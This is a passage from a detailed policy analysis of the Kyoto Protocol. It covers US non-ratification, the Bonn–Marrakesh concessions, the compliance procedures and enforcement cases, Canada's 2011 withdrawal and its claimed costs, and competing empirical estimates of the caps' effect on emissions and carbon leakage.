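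Cost estimates varied widely. One article that Hagel placed in the record cited a forecast by Charles River Associates, an economic modelling firm, and translated it into 250,000 lost jobs. Hagel quoted an estimate of 1.25 to 1.5 million from the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions. The administration promised its own assessment for over a year, then abandoned it shortly before the vote. After Kyoto, the government's Energy Information Administration projected costs of between 100 billion and 397 billion dollars a year. *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* (Lieberman, 2009), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, cites that range as proof that the treaty failed the economic test. The top of the range is about four times the bottom, so the figures show that compliance could have been expensive but not how expensive.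 Opponents had little reason to accept the lower figures before governments had agreed the rules for emissions trading.

Industry lobbied hard against the treaty, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Report 105-54* (1997) includes a long appendix of testimony from companies and unions. Manufacturers warned that investment would move abroad, and the American Farm Bureau called the treaty a back-door energy tax. But the AFL-CIO also opposed it, and senators with strong environmental records voted for the resolution. Lobbying probably strengthened concerns about jobs and prices that many senators already had, but we can't tell from the testimony and votes how much of the opposition was due to lobbying and how much to those existing concerns.

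The Senate's two-thirds requirement explains less of the refusal than one might expect. It would have mattered if 55 or 60 senators had supported the treaty, but the resolution passed without opposition. The treaty's terms would therefore have failed a simple majority vote too, at least in 1997. After 2001 the president was also opposed, so the treaty would have failed under any voting rule. The requirement mattered more later, because it made the refusal harder to reverse. Australia reversed its position after one election, but an American president who wanted to join would also have needed two-thirds of the Senate.

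The remaining explanation is that the administration agreed to a treaty it knew could not pass. Hagel warned in July 1997 that negotiating a treaty with no hope of ratification would damage American credibility. Lieberman argues that Clinton withheld the treaty because he knew he could not get the votes. Wirth's reported briefing suggests that officials knew Kyoto itself would fail the developing-country test. It does not show that they expected the treaty to fail permanently, and Eizenstat's statements suggest that they hoped to bring developing countries in afterwards. That was unlikely to work, because the United States had already agreed to its own cap and had little left to offer developing countries in exchange for theirs.

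Canada is a useful test of these explanations. Its emissions in 2001 were more than 20 per cent above their 1990 level, its target was 6 per cent below that level, and its companies feared competition from American firms without a cap. It ratified anyway in 2002, when polls put public support at around 70 per cent, so high costs and competitors without caps did not make refusal inevitable. *The Comparative Politics of Climate Change*, which compares the United States and Australia with four jurisdictions that ratified, looks to electoral incentives, policymakers' own principles and political institutions to explain the difference. In the United States, all three worked against ratification after 2001.

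### What the others gave up at Bonn and Marrakesh

When Bush rejected the treaty, governments had not yet agreed on the detailed rules for emissions trading and forests. They reached a political agreement at Bonn in July 2001 and completed most of the rules at Marrakesh that November. An American official at Bonn told a diarist for Grist (2001), an environmental magazine, that other countries were welcome to shoot themselves in the foot. The Americans had promised not to obstruct the talks and did not offer an alternative.

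The American withdrawal may have helped the negotiators reach a deal. The National Interest's *Bonn Voyage* argues that Bush's abrupt rejection, made without consulting other countries, united them around the treaty. Babiker, Jacoby and colleagues (2002), in *The evolution of a climate regime*, also count the withdrawal among the key factors in the deal. But the other countries' determination to save the treaty also weakened their bargaining position. The European Union needed Russia for the treaty to enter into force, and it could lose few others.

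According to *Climate Politics From Kyoto to Bonn* (Böhringer, 2001), the treaty survived only because the European Union accepted effectively looser limits for Japan, Canada, Australia and Russia. Governments allowed more generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests and placed no ceiling on the number of units a country could buy abroad, but they left the limits in Annex B unchanged.

Forest credits can weaken a cap considerably. For example, a country with a 6 per cent target, like Japan's and Canada's, and base-year emissions of 100 Mt would receive an allowance of 470 Mt for the five years. If it could also claim 3 Mt a year for forests that would have grown anyway, its allowance would rise to 485 Mt, or 97 per cent of its base-year emissions. It would then have to cut emissions by only 3 per cent, although its treaty target would still be 6 per cent. These figures are illustrative,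 and the real concessions differed from country to country.

Unlimited trading mattered most to Russia and Ukraine, which had large surpluses to sell. It also helped countries that expected to miss their targets at home, since they could buy those surplus units. Because the United States had refused to join, the protocol needed Russia's consent to enter into force and almost needed Japan's.

### What the loss of the largest buyer did to the caps

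The United States would also have been the largest buyer of units, so its departure changed the balance between countries that needed units and countries that had them to spare. The earlier example shows this if we add a third country. Country A is 30 Mt short over the five years, country B has 60 Mt of hot air, and country C, a large economy, is 90 Mt short.

| Mt over five years | With country C | Without country C |
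|---|---|---|
| Units that buyers need | 120 | 30 |
| Surplus units for sale | 60 | 60 |
| Cuts that buyers still have to make | 60 | 0 |

With C in the treaty, buyers use up the whole surplus and must still cut emissions by 60 Mt. Once C leaves, it has no obligation to cut, and A can cover its shortfall with half of B's surplus, so A's cap no longer forces it to cut either. The price of a unit then falls towards zero, unless B holds units back.

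Economists found much the same effect when they simulated the real treaty. *Climate Politics from Kyoto to Bonn* (Böhringer 2002), the journal version of the 2001 paper, used a computable general equilibrium model, which simulates how prices and production adjust across countries and industries. It estimated that the American withdrawal and the Bonn rules together would leave emissions as high as if no country had a binding cap. The 2001 version described the result as "a symbolic treaty", though one that might make later commitments easier.

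Böhringer also simulated American compliance under the same Bonn rules and found that the treaty would have substantially cut global emissions at small cost to the industrialised countries. This suggests the loss of the United States did more damage than the concessions on forests and trading. It also weakens the American cost objection in hindsight, although Bush had rejected the treaty before governments agreed those rules.

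*On the Consequences of the US Withdrawal from the Kyoto-Bonn Protocol* modelled technical progress as responding to climate policy and found that the price of emission units would drop by less than most other studies had predicted. One plausible reason is that cheap units weaken the incentive to develop cleaner technology, which keeps emissions, and therefore demand for units, higher. Sellers could also support the price by withholding units or saving them for a later period, and Russia was best placed to do so because it had the largest surplus.

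All of these estimates were made before the treaty took effect, and they depended on forecasts of emissions around 2010. The size of the effect varies among them, but in every one the treaty imposes much less on the countries that stayed than it would have with the United States in it.

### Russia's decision

At Marrakesh, many governments hoped to bring the treaty into force by the Johannesburg summit on sustainable development in August and September 2002. The European Union and Japan joined a few months before the summit, and Canada followed in December. But without the United States, Australia and Russia, the remaining Annex I states accounted for at most 44.4 per cent of 1990 emissions. Adding Australia would have raised the total only to 46.5 per cent, so with the United States outside, the treaty could not reach 55 per cent without Russia.

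The American exit had strengthened Russia's bargaining position but made the treaty less valuable to it. *On the Consequences of the US Withdrawal from the Kyoto-Bonn Protocol* considered both this added leverage and Russia's possible incentive to follow the United States out. Russia's cap was unlikely to force any cuts, so ratification would cost it little. The main benefit was the right to sell surplus units, which were worth less without American buyers. But Russia could not hold out forever, because its units would be worth nothing if the treaty never took effect.

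Russia delayed for three years after Marrakesh. Its parliament approved the treaty in late 2004, and the government deposited its ratification on 18 November. That raised the ratifying countries' share of 1990 emissions to just over 61 per cent, and the treaty took effect 90 days later, on 16 February 2005. The capped countries then had less than three years before their emissions began to count against the caps.

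## The compliance penalty and Canada's withdrawal

When the Kyoto Protocol took effect in February 2005, governments had agreed on a penalty for exceeding a cap but had not formally adopted it. Article 18 left that to the first meeting of the treaty's members, held in Montreal at the end of that year. A country that exceeded its cap in one commitment period had to make up the excess, plus 30 per cent, in the next. Canada was on course to exceed its cap by a large amount, and it left the treaty before the penalty could apply.

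### How a case reached the enforcement branch

UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005, decision 27/CMP.1) set up a Compliance Committee of twenty members, with ten in a facilitative branch and ten in an enforcement branch. Members serve as individuals and do not represent their governments.

The facilitative branch advises countries that are struggling. Before or during a commitment period, it can warn a country that it may miss its cap, arrange technical or financial help and make recommendations, but it cannot punish countries. It also oversees some of the treaty's vaguer duties, such as the rule that purchases abroad must be "supplemental" to action at home. The enforcement branch, whose members must have legal experience, decides whether a capped country has kept within its cap, met its reporting duties and qualified to use the flexibility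 mechanisms.

A case begins with a "question of implementation", a formal doubt about whether a country has met one of its duties. Expert reviewers can raise one in their report on a country's inventory or accounts. A country can raise one about itself, or about another country if it provides supporting information. The chairs and vice-chairs of the two branches have seven days to assign the question to a branch, according to UNFCCC's *Rules of procedure of the Compliance Committee of the Kyoto Protocol* (2022). The assigned branch then has three weeks to dismiss questions that are trivial, unfounded or unrelated to the treaty's requirements.

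In an enforcement case, the country has ten weeks to reply in writing and can ask for a hearing, normally in public. After a preliminary finding it has ten more weeks to object, and the enforcement branch then makes its final decision. If everyone uses all the time allowed, the process takes about 36 weeks. Cases about the right to trade follow a faster procedure that takes about 15 weeks.

A decision needs the support of three-quarters of the members voting, including a majority of the members from Annex I countries and a majority of the others. If Annex I countries hold four of the ten seats, two of their members can block a finding that the other eight support.

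A country can appeal only against a finding about its cap, and only on the ground that the process was unfair. The appeal goes to the meeting of all the treaty's members, which can override the enforcement branch only by a three-quarters majority and must then send the case back to it. Climate Action Network (2021), a coalition of environmental groups, calls the right to appeal a significant concession to developing countries, which wanted the branch to stay under the wider membership's oversight.

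### What a country owed for missing its cap

Once reviewers had finished checking the final year's emissions, a country had 100 days to buy units to cover any shortfall before the branch could declare that it had missed its cap. The Bonn draft of July 2001, UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms on compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2001), had allowed only a month.

If the country was still short after that, the branch had to apply three consequences:

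- It deducted 1.3 tonnes from the country's assigned amount for the second commitment period for every tonne of excess.
- It required an action plan within three months, explaining the failure and how the country would meet its next cap. The plan had to give priority to measures at home, and the country had to report on its progress every year.
- It suspended the country's right to sell units through emissions trading until the country could show that it would meet its next cap.

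The rules contain no fine. The consequences are meant to restore compliance and encourage countries to comply. A fine would have raised money without reducing emissions, while the deduction, if a country honoured it, would more than make up for the excess emissions.

Country A from the earlier examples has an allowance of 470 Mt and emits 500 Mt over five years. If it buys nothing, it is 30 Mt over and loses 39 Mt from its next allowance. If the periods are five years apart, the extra 30 per cent amounts to interest of about 5.4 per cent a year.

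Country A can also miss its next cap. In the table, it keeps the same target, emits 500 Mt in every period and never buys a unit. The rate also stays at 1.3, although under the rules the rate for later periods was to be set by amendment.

| Five-year period | Allowance after deduction (Mt) | Emissions (Mt) | Excess (Mt) | Deduction carried forward (Mt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 470 | 500 | 30 | 39 |
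| Second | 431 | 500 | 69 | 90 |
| Third | 380 | 500 | 120 | 156 |
| Fourth | 314 | 500 | 186 | 241 |

After twenty years the country owes 241 Mt and has not cut its emissions. The rules have no further step for a country that keeps postponing its debt.

The penalty also works only if there is a next cap to deduct it from. Article 21 requires a country's written consent to its target, so a country that owes a deduction can refuse a new target or bargain for a looser one. Country A would cancel its whole penalty by negotiating a target of 101.8 per cent instead of 94 per cent.

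Suppose a unit costs 10 dollars in both periods, and ignore interest. Country A can comply now for 300 million dollars or pay 390 million dollars later, but it pays the larger sum only if it accepts a next cap that does not compensate it for the deduction. Complying now has the lower expected cost only if the government puts the chance of accepting such a cap above 77 per cent (300 divided by 390). Raising the penalty rate from 1.3 to 2 would lower this threshold to 50 per cent, but no rate would deter a government that had already decided to refuse the next cap.

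### Why the consequences were not legally binding

Article 18 requires a treaty amendment for any compliance procedures "entailing binding consequences". Governments kept putting off a decision on this. A draft from later in 2001, UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2001), left the system's legal form to the first meeting of the treaty's members. At that meeting, held in Montreal in 2005, Saudi Arabia proposed an amendment, but the members adopted the rules by an ordinary decision and planned to settle the amendment question by December 2007. They never adopted an amendment, and the enforcement branch was still citing the 2005 decision as its authority in 2025.

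An amendment would not have solved the problem entirely, because under Article 20 it binds only the members that accept it. A government that expected to miss its cap could have declined. The process is also slow, since an amendment takes effect only after three-quarters of the members accept it. The Doha Amendment, which needed the same share of acceptances, took eight years to take effect.

Klaus Toepfer, the head of the UN Environment Programme, said in March 2006 that the compliance system gave the treaty "teeth" (IEMA, *Compliance body set up for Kyoto Protocol on reducing greenhouse gases*, 2006). By contrast, Horner (2010) called the Montreal decision "inherently non-binding" and its provisions at best discretionary incentives. That paper, *An Assessment of Montreal COP MOP 1*, came from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that opposed the treaty.

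Each was right about part of the system. The right to trade was a conditional benefit that members had granted each other. Another Montreal decision, 2/CMP.1, made that right depend on a country's reporting, so the branch could take it away without an amendment, and did. The deduction is different because it changes how much a country may lawfully emit. It is hard to see how an ordinary decision could impose that on a country that objected, so Horner's criticism is much stronger for the caps than for the reporting rules.

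### The cases the branch heard

The UNFCCC lists twelve cases before the enforcement branch, involving eleven countries, since Ukraine appears twice. Most concerned the quality of a country's records.

| Main subject of the case | Countries |
|---|---|
| National system for estimating emissions | Greece, Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine, Lithuania |
| National registry of units | Canada |
| Calculation of the assigned amount | Croatia |
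| Dispute over corrections to an inventory | Slovakia |
| Late inventory reports | Monaco |
| Reporting, registry and emission estimates | Kazakhstan |
| Failure to hand in units to cover emissions | Liechtenstein |

In April 2008, in one of its first cases, the branch found that Greece had not maintained the staff and procedures it needed to estimate its emissions properly, and suspended it from all three flexibility mechanisms. Greece submitted revised plans, and the branch restored its rights that November, according to the Climate Litigation Database, an online record of climate cases. Romania's case took longer, with a final decision against it in August 2011 and a decision on reinstatement in July 2012, according to the database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Romania under the Kyoto Protocol*. Alexander Zahar, a scholar of climate law, writes that most of the early cases involved faults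 in institutional design that countries soon fixed.

This record supports the idea of a facilitative system, which treats a failure as a problem to fix. Several of these governments lacked staff or working procedures, and a heavy penalty would not have provided them. Harsher rules might also have kept countries out of a treaty that had barely entered into force. But the branch could suspend countries from trading as well as advise them, and suspension could cost Romania, Bulgaria, Ukraine and Lithuania money because they were potential sellers of hot air. It had much less force against a country that needed to buy units and had none to sell.

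Liechtenstein's case shows how the penalty for a missed cap worked in practice. To comply, a country must "retire" enough units to cover its emissions by moving them into a special account. Liechtenstein held more than enough for the second commitment period but had retired none by the deadline of 9 September 2023, which it blamed on changes in its leadership and registry system. UNFCCC's *Final Decision* (2025), which the branch adopted on 4 February 2025, found that Liechtenstein had breached its cap and applied all three consequences.

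Two of the three penalties had no practical effect. The deduction applied to "the subsequent commitment period", but governments had never agreed on a third period. The time for trading units from the second period had passed, so the branch noted that Liechtenstein could not sell any even if the ban on sales were lifted. Under the action plan, Liechtenstein trained staff and wrote new procedures. The branch also asked the administrator of the transaction log to let Liechtenstein retire the units late, "on an exceptional basis". Liechtenstein retired 1,558,777 of them on 9 September 2025, and the branch closed the case that month, according to UNFCCC's *Decision on Resolution of the Question of Implementation with Respect to Liechtenstein* (2025).

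Liechtenstein wanted to comply and had the units to do it. The harder test for the system was a large emitter that had neither.

### Canada's record

Canada accepted a cap of 6 per cent below its 1990 emissions and ratified the treaty in December 2002 under Jean Chrétien's Liberal government. It emitted about 715 Mt that year, while its cap allowed an average of about 556 Mt a year from 2008.

The federal government could sign a treaty, but the provinces controlled energy and therefore much of climate policy. Federal programmes included the One Tonne Challenge of 2004, which asked each Canadian to cut their emissions by a tonne. Meanwhile, the oil industry was growing, and the federal government forecast that emissions from upgrading and refining heavy oil would rise from 29 Mt in 2004 to 63 Mt in 2010. Canada was also the only country in the Americas with a binding cap.

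Stephen Harper, a Conservative who had called Kyoto a "socialist scheme" in a 2002 fundraising letter, became prime minister in early 2006 and replaced the Kyoto policies with his own plan. At the UN climate conference in Bali in December 2007, his environment minister, John Baird, argued that Canada would not try to meet its target because it was unable to. In 2008 Canada emitted 734.6 Mt, 24.1 per cent more than in 1990. Emissions fell to about 690 Mt in 2009, largely because of the recession.

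Harper's government lacked a majority in Parliament, and in 2007 the opposition parties passed the Kyoto Protocol Implementation Act, which required the government to publish a plan for meeting the target. In its May 2008 plan, the government put emissions at 721 Mt, 29 per cent above the target. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, sued the government for failing to comply with the Act. The Federal Court ruled in 2008 that enforcing the Act was up to Parliament, not the courts, and the group's appeals failed. Daniel Turp, a law professor, later challenged the withdrawal and lost in 2012. By then Harper had a majority, and Parliament had repealed the Act that June as part of a budget bill.

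The facilitative branch was supposed to give early warnings, but it seems to have had little influence on this. IISD, a Canadian research institute that reports on UN talks, records that one branch of the committee, apparently the facilitative one, agreed to keep considering reports on Canada and Italy "with a view to determining any appropriate action".

### The shortfall and the 14 billion dollars

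Environment minister Peter Kent announced Canada's withdrawal in December 2011, a day after a UN climate conference in Durban. He argued that Kyoto could not work because it did not cover the United States and China, the two largest emitters. He also claimed that withdrawal would save Canada $14 billion in penalties.

The treaty had no such penalties, so the figure makes sense only as the cost of buying enough units to comply. We can test it by estimating how many units Canada needed. If its 2008 emissions of 734.6 Mt were 24.1 per cent above the 1990 level, that level was about 592 Mt. (Some accounts give 461 Mt for 1990, which is far too low for all six gases and probably covers only carbon dioxide.) The cap for the five years was then:

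0.94 × 592 × 5 ≈ 2,780 Mt

When Kent spoke, the latest emissions figures were for 2009. If emissions had stayed at the 2009 level through 2012, the five-year total would have been about 3,495 Mt and the shortfall about 710 Mt. If they had returned to the 2008 level from 2010, the total would have been about 3,630 Mt and the shortfall about 850 Mt. These estimates exclude credits and debits for forests.

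Kent's 14 billion dollars therefore implies a price of between 16 and 20 dollars a tonne. The number of tonnes behind his claim was plausible, but the price is doubtful. A later estimate put the cost of compliance at roughly 700 million dollars, about a twentieth of Kent's figure, or about a dollar a tonne or slightly less. We would expect units to be cheap after the United States left and the former communist countries kept their surplus. That estimate was made with hindsight, but Canada did not have to buy at 2011 prices, because it could have waited until the 100-day period after the final review.

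There was a political objection to buying as well. Canada would have paid other countries, possibly for hot air, without reducing anyone's emissions.

### Article 27 and the cost of leaving

Article 27 of the Kyoto Protocol lets a country give notice of withdrawal once the treaty has been in force for it for three years. The withdrawal takes effect a year after the notice arrives. Canada could therefore have given notice in February 2008 and left as early as February 2009. It gave notice on 15 December 2011 and left on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the first commitment period ended.

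The timing of Canada's withdrawal probably mattered. Under the general law of treaties, a country that leaves remains responsible for breaches it committed as a member. But Kyoto's cap applied to total emissions over five years, and Canada left before the five years were complete. If its notice had arrived in January 2012, Canada would still have been a member when the period ended on 31 December 2012, and would have been responsible for its full five-year total.

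Canada could have left later and still avoided the enforcement branch. Countries report a year's emissions about two years later, and reviewers must check the reports before the 100 days for buying units can start. The second commitment period ended in December 2020, but its 100 days did not end until September 2023. A country could wait until a period was over, see that it had missed its cap, give notice and leave before the branch opened a case. It might still have breached the treaty, but it would no longer be a member by the time the branch could apply the penalty.

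Canada had three options at the end of 2011:

| Option | What it involved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Buy about 710 to 850 Mt of units | Between 0.7 and 14 billion dollars, depending on the price |
| Stay and miss the cap | A public finding of non-compliance, an action plan, yearly reports, no right to sell units and a deduction of about 930 to 1,100 Mt from the next cap | No payment, unless Canada accepted another cap |
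| Withdraw | Written notice and a year's wait | No payment, but criticism from other governments |

If Canada had accepted a second cap with the same 6 per cent target for 2013 to 2020, the deduction would have lowered its allowed average emissions to 26 to 29 per cent below 1990 levels. Its emissions had recently been 24 per cent above those levels. But Canada had already said in 2010 that it would not take a second cap. Its voluntary pledge under the 2009 Copenhagen Accord was 607 Mt by 2020, about 3 per cent above its 1990 level.

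Complying would therefore have cost Canada a lot of money, while neither leaving nor staying and missing the cap would have cost it any. Leaving had only slight advantages over missing the cap. It spared the government a formal finding against it and ended the obligation to produce plans and reports for a target it had given up on. A government that cared more about its reputation for keeping agreements might have preferred to stay, miss the cap and negotiate, but Harper's government had campaigned against the treaty for years.

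No other country withdrew. Japan and Russia also refused a second cap, but Article 21 allowed them to do so without leaving the treaty.

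## What the caps did to emissions

After Canada left, 36 countries still had caps for the first commitment period, 2008 to 2012, and all 36 complied. Settling the accounts took nearly three years. Hundreds of experts wrote more than 200 technical reviews of the countries' figures, and countries short of units could still buy them between 10 August and 18 November 2015, according to UNFCCC's *Developed Countries Enter Final Phase of Kyoto Protocol 1st Period* (2015).

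*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) analysed the final figures and found that nine countries had emitted more than their caps allowed and needed units from abroad: Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland. Their combined excess was only about 1 per cent of the emissions under the caps, according to the journal's press release, *Final Kyoto analysis shows 100% compliance* (2016).

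Morel and Shishlov (2014), in *Ex-Post Evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol*, calculated from preliminary data that four of the other 27 countries, Australia, Italy, New Zealand and Slovenia, were over their caps until they applied the rules on forests and land. Australia gained most, because of a sentence on land clearing that it had added to the protocol in the last negotiating meeting. That sentence raised its base-year emissions by 31.6 per cent. Combined with its target of an 8 per cent increase, this gave Australia an allowance about 42 per cent above its base-year emissions excluding land, though it also had to count emissions from any clearing that continued.

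Iceland had a different concession. A 2001 decision for very small emitters let it leave four industrial installations, about 14 per cent of its emissions, out of its total, but it was still among the nine.

The 36 countries had agreed as a group to bring their emissions 4 per cent below the base year. Their emissions fell by 24 per cent.

### Where the surplus came from

The group beat its caps by an average of 2.4 billion tonnes (Gt) a year. Shishlov and colleagues attributed 2.2 Gt to hot air, the spare allowances of the former communist states, and 0.4 Gt to the forest and land rules. If the United States and Canada had taken part with their actual emissions, they would have used up a net 1.0 Gt of the surplus.

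The estimate of hot air depends on how much of the fall in emissions is attributed to economic collapse. Morel and Shishlov counted the fall in the former communist states' emissions between the base year and 1997, when governments set the targets and those economies were starting to recover. They got 2.22 Gt a year, or 18.5 per cent of the whole group's base-year emissions. This may be a little low, because it leaves out any later fall that also came from closing old factories.

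Shishlov and colleagues stress that none of these factors would have put the group over its caps on its own. This is correct, but the factors are not alternatives. They are all tonnes in the same account, so we can subtract them one after another:

| Step | Balance (Gt a year) |
|---|---|
| Surplus under the treaty's rules | 2.4 |
| Without the forest and land rules | 2.0 |
| Also without hot air | −0.2 |
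| Also with the United States and Canada | −1.2 |

Morel and Shishlov did most of this calculation in 2014. They left out forests, removed hot air and added the two North American countries, and also found a shortfall of about 1.2 Gt a year, or 6.4 per cent of base-year emissions. Clean development mechanism credits, issued for projects in developing countries, came to about 0.3 Gt a year and would have covered a quarter of the shortfall.

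According to the press release, the group would have complied even without hot air. The table shows a margin of only 0.2 Gt in that case, less than the 0.4 Gt from forests and land. The 1.2 Gt shortfall measures how much more countries would have had to cut under a treaty that included the United States and had no hot air. It does not forecast mass non-compliance, because tighter caps would have given governments a reason to cut more.

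American membership alone would not have been enough to make the caps cut emissions. Böhringer's simulations, made before the treaty took effect, suggested that the caps would cut emissions substantially if the United States took part. But on the final figures, the group would still have had surplus allowances of about 1.4 Gt a year with the United States and Canada included. The financial crisis explains much of the difference between the simulations and the outcome. Developed countries' annual emissions fell by 1.5 Gt between 2007 and 2009, about the size of that surplus. Emissions in the former communist states also recovered less than negotiators had expected.

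### Estimates of what would have happened without caps

Some of the fall in emissions since 1990 would have happened without the caps, so the fall alone does not measure their effect. Economists have tried to estimate what capped countries would have emitted without caps and compare that with what they did emit. Most looked only at carbon dioxide. The main difficulty is that capped countries were richer than the others and grew more slowly, so a simple comparison of the two groups would attribute existing differences to the treaty.

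*Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) compared average emissions in 1997–2000 with those in 2004–2007 in 40 countries, which together produced over 80 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide. Emissions per head rose by about 4 per cent in countries with caps and 20 per cent in the others. But governments that expected low emissions may have been readier to accept a cap, so the paper used instrumental variables, which affect whether a country took a cap but should have no other connection to its emissions. The main one was membership of the International Criminal Court, on the reasoning that governments that like multilateral treaties tend to join both the court and the protocol.

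"Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations" estimates that a cap lowered a country's domestic emissions by about 7 per cent. The estimate was 5.4 per cent excluding China and 7.7 per cent excluding four countries that had inherited heavy industry from central planning, including Germany and Poland. The data stop in 2007, a year before emissions began to count against the caps, so the estimate covers only what governments and companies did in advance.

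Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso (2015), in *Did the Kyoto Protocol fail?*, used data on 170 countries from 1992 to 2009. They paired capped countries with uncapped ones that had similar growth in income, population and emissions, and compared how the two groups' emissions changed. Their preferred estimate is also a 7 per cent reduction in emissions. Without the pairing the estimate was 19 per cent, and with instrumental variables 30 per cent, although a statistical test cast doubt on those instruments. They also found that capped countries emitted 9 per cent less per unit of economic output. They acknowledge that rich countries might have made the same effort without a treaty.

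A third group of estimates uses synthetic control. The researcher compares a capped country with a weighted mix of uncapped ones, choosing the weights so that the mix matches the country before the treaty. Any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. *The Kyoto protocol* (Maamoun, 2019) applied a generalised version of the method to the industrialised countries. In the Climate Foresight interview *Yes, it was a success*, Maamoun put their emissions at about 7 per cent below the level expected without Kyoto.

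Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, also used synthetic control but reached the opposite conclusion. They studied 15 Western countries separately, with data from 1980 to 2010, and built two twins for each, one from uncapped countries with high or upper-middle incomes and one from US states. To judge whether a gap was meaningful, they ran the same procedure on regions without a cap and checked whether the capped country stood out. Canada did not stand out. Its emissions stayed within 3 per cent of its twin made from uncapped countries, and between 5 per cent below and 13 per cent above the one made from US states.

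Across all 15 countries and both sets of twins, Almer and Winkler found one statistically significant reduction, in Belgium in 2005. Moving the starting date to 1997, when governments adopted the treaty, or to 2004, when Russia ratified it, made little difference. The abstract of their published article, *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, reports "very little evidence" of a reduction among the major emitters.

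| Study | Countries | Comparison | Effect on domestic emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aichele and Felbermayr | 40 countries | Uncapped countries, using court membership to correct for who joined | About 7% lower |
| Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso | 170 countries | Uncapped countries with similar growth | 7% lower (other versions 10–30%) |
| Maamoun | Industrialised countries as a group | Synthetic twins from uncapped countries | About 7% lower |
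| Almer and Winkler | 15 Western countries, one by one | Synthetic twins from uncapped countries or US states | No lasting reduction |

### Why the estimates disagree

Almer and Winkler argue that the estimates of 7 to 10 per cent are spurious. Comparing changes in emissions between capped and uncapped countries works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the treaty. Emissions in capped countries were fairly stable before 1997, while those in uncapped countries were already rising, and the gap kept widening afterwards. When Almer and Winkler balanced the two groups' earlier trends, the estimated effect disappeared.

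Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso's evidence partly supports this criticism. They show that emissions in capped and uncapped high-income countries moved almost in parallel until the early 1990s and then separated. They take the earlier parallel as support for their method, but a treaty adopted in December 1997 cannot have caused a gap that opened in the early 1990s, although the 1992 climate convention may have contributed. They also tested for differences before Kyoto, but they compared levels of emissions, while Almer and Winkler's objection is about trends.

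Almer and Winkler's estimates also have problems. When the comparison uses uncapped countries, Britain's emissions in 2010 are 54 per cent above its twin's and France's are 55 per cent above. The caps cannot have raised British emissions by half, so those twins must have been poor guides to what Britain and France would have done. Even before the treaty, the twins' emissions differed from the real countries' by 2 to 19 per cent. Errors of that size could easily hide a 7 per cent reduction in one country. The method can detect a large shock, as it did with the effect of the Soviet collapse on Poland's emissions. The results are therefore good evidence against a large effect in any of the 15 countries, but much weaker evidence against a small one.

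Maamoun's related explanation for the disagreement is that studies of single countries miss what the group achieved together. Averaging over many countries can reveal a small effect because errors in individual countries partly cancel out, but not if the errors all run in the same direction, as they would if the earlier trends differed.

The caps most likely reduced emissions modestly on average, probably by less than 7 per cent. Three studies arrived at 7 per cent, but two of them are open to the objection about trends. Maamoun's is harder to dismiss because her method tries to match the earlier path of emissions. *Heterogeneous impacts of climate agreements*, which uses more recent data covering 1990 to 2020, reports steady progress in the EU and in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. It does not settle the question, because it examines Kyoto and the Paris Agreement together and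 the OECD includes the United States, which never had a Kyoto cap.

### Carbon in imported goods

A capped country can lower its own emissions by importing steel that it used to make. The emissions then appear in another country's inventory, and global emissions do not fall. This effect is called leakage, and American opponents of the treaty had predicted it in 1997.

Aichele and Felbermayr calculated each country's carbon footprint, which counts the emissions from making everything its residents use, wherever the goods come from. They traced goods and their components through national production statistics and multiplied each industry's output by its emissions per unit of output. Caps did not lower footprints. Their preferred estimate shows an increase of almost 9 per cent, though it only narrowly passes a loose test of statistical significance. Net imports of carbon, as a share of domestic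 emissions, rose by about 17 percentage points. In a companion paper on trade between pairs of countries, *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2011), they found that caps raised the carbon in imports from uncapped countries by about 8 per cent.

Taken literally, the footprint results mean that leakage cancelled everything the caps achieved at home. An earlier calculation by the same economists, published on the economics site VoxEU, suggested that leakage cancelled a much smaller share. Its estimates of domestic savings ranged from 0 to 9 per cent, with a median of 2.85 per cent. The extra carbon imports equalled about 40 per cent of the savings at the median estimate and about 12 per cent at the highest.

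The growth of world trade is a competing explanation for the imports. China joined the World Trade Organization at about the time most capped countries ratified Kyoto, and the share of the world's emissions embodied in traded goods rose from about 9 per cent in 2002 to 15 per cent in 2007. Aichele and Felbermayr dropped China from the sample and still found an increase of 16 percentage points, so China alone does not explain the result. But the United States had no cap and also imported more carbon. According to Inside Climate News' *Rich Nations’ Greenhouse Gas Cuts Canceled Out by Imported Goods*, American emissions rose by 17 per cent between 1990 and 2008, or 25 per cent with trade included. Europe's fell by 6 per cent, or 1 per cent with trade included. The adjustment was slightly larger for the United States, so much of the shift probably came from the growth of world trade and would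 have happened without caps.

According to Morel and Shishlov, the value of industrial output in the Western capped countries rose by about 3 per cent between 1990 and 2010, while industry's direct emissions fell by about 21 per cent. Those countries therefore did not cut emissions simply by producing less. They may have moved from dirtier industries to cleaner ones, but we cannot tell from these totals how much of the fall came from that and how much from better technology.

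The caps also left out fuel for international flights and shipping, because governments lacked reliable data and could not agree on which country was responsible for the emissions. Between 1990 and 2012, these emissions rose by 52 per cent in the 36 countries, and their share of those countries' total rose from 2.1 to 4.4 per cent.

### What the credits were worth

The value of the clean development credits depends on how many of the projects would have gone ahead without them. The compliance accounts cannot show this, because they record genuine and worthless credits in the same way, but they do show how large the effect of worthless credits could have been.

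Countries did not need most of these credits to comply. The nine countries' combined excess was roughly 0.1 Gt a year, about a third of what the mechanism supplied. Companies bought many of the rest, mainly because the EU's emissions trading system accepted them in place of its own allowances. The fifteen countries that were EU members in 1997 took in more than a billion credits from the two project mechanisms.

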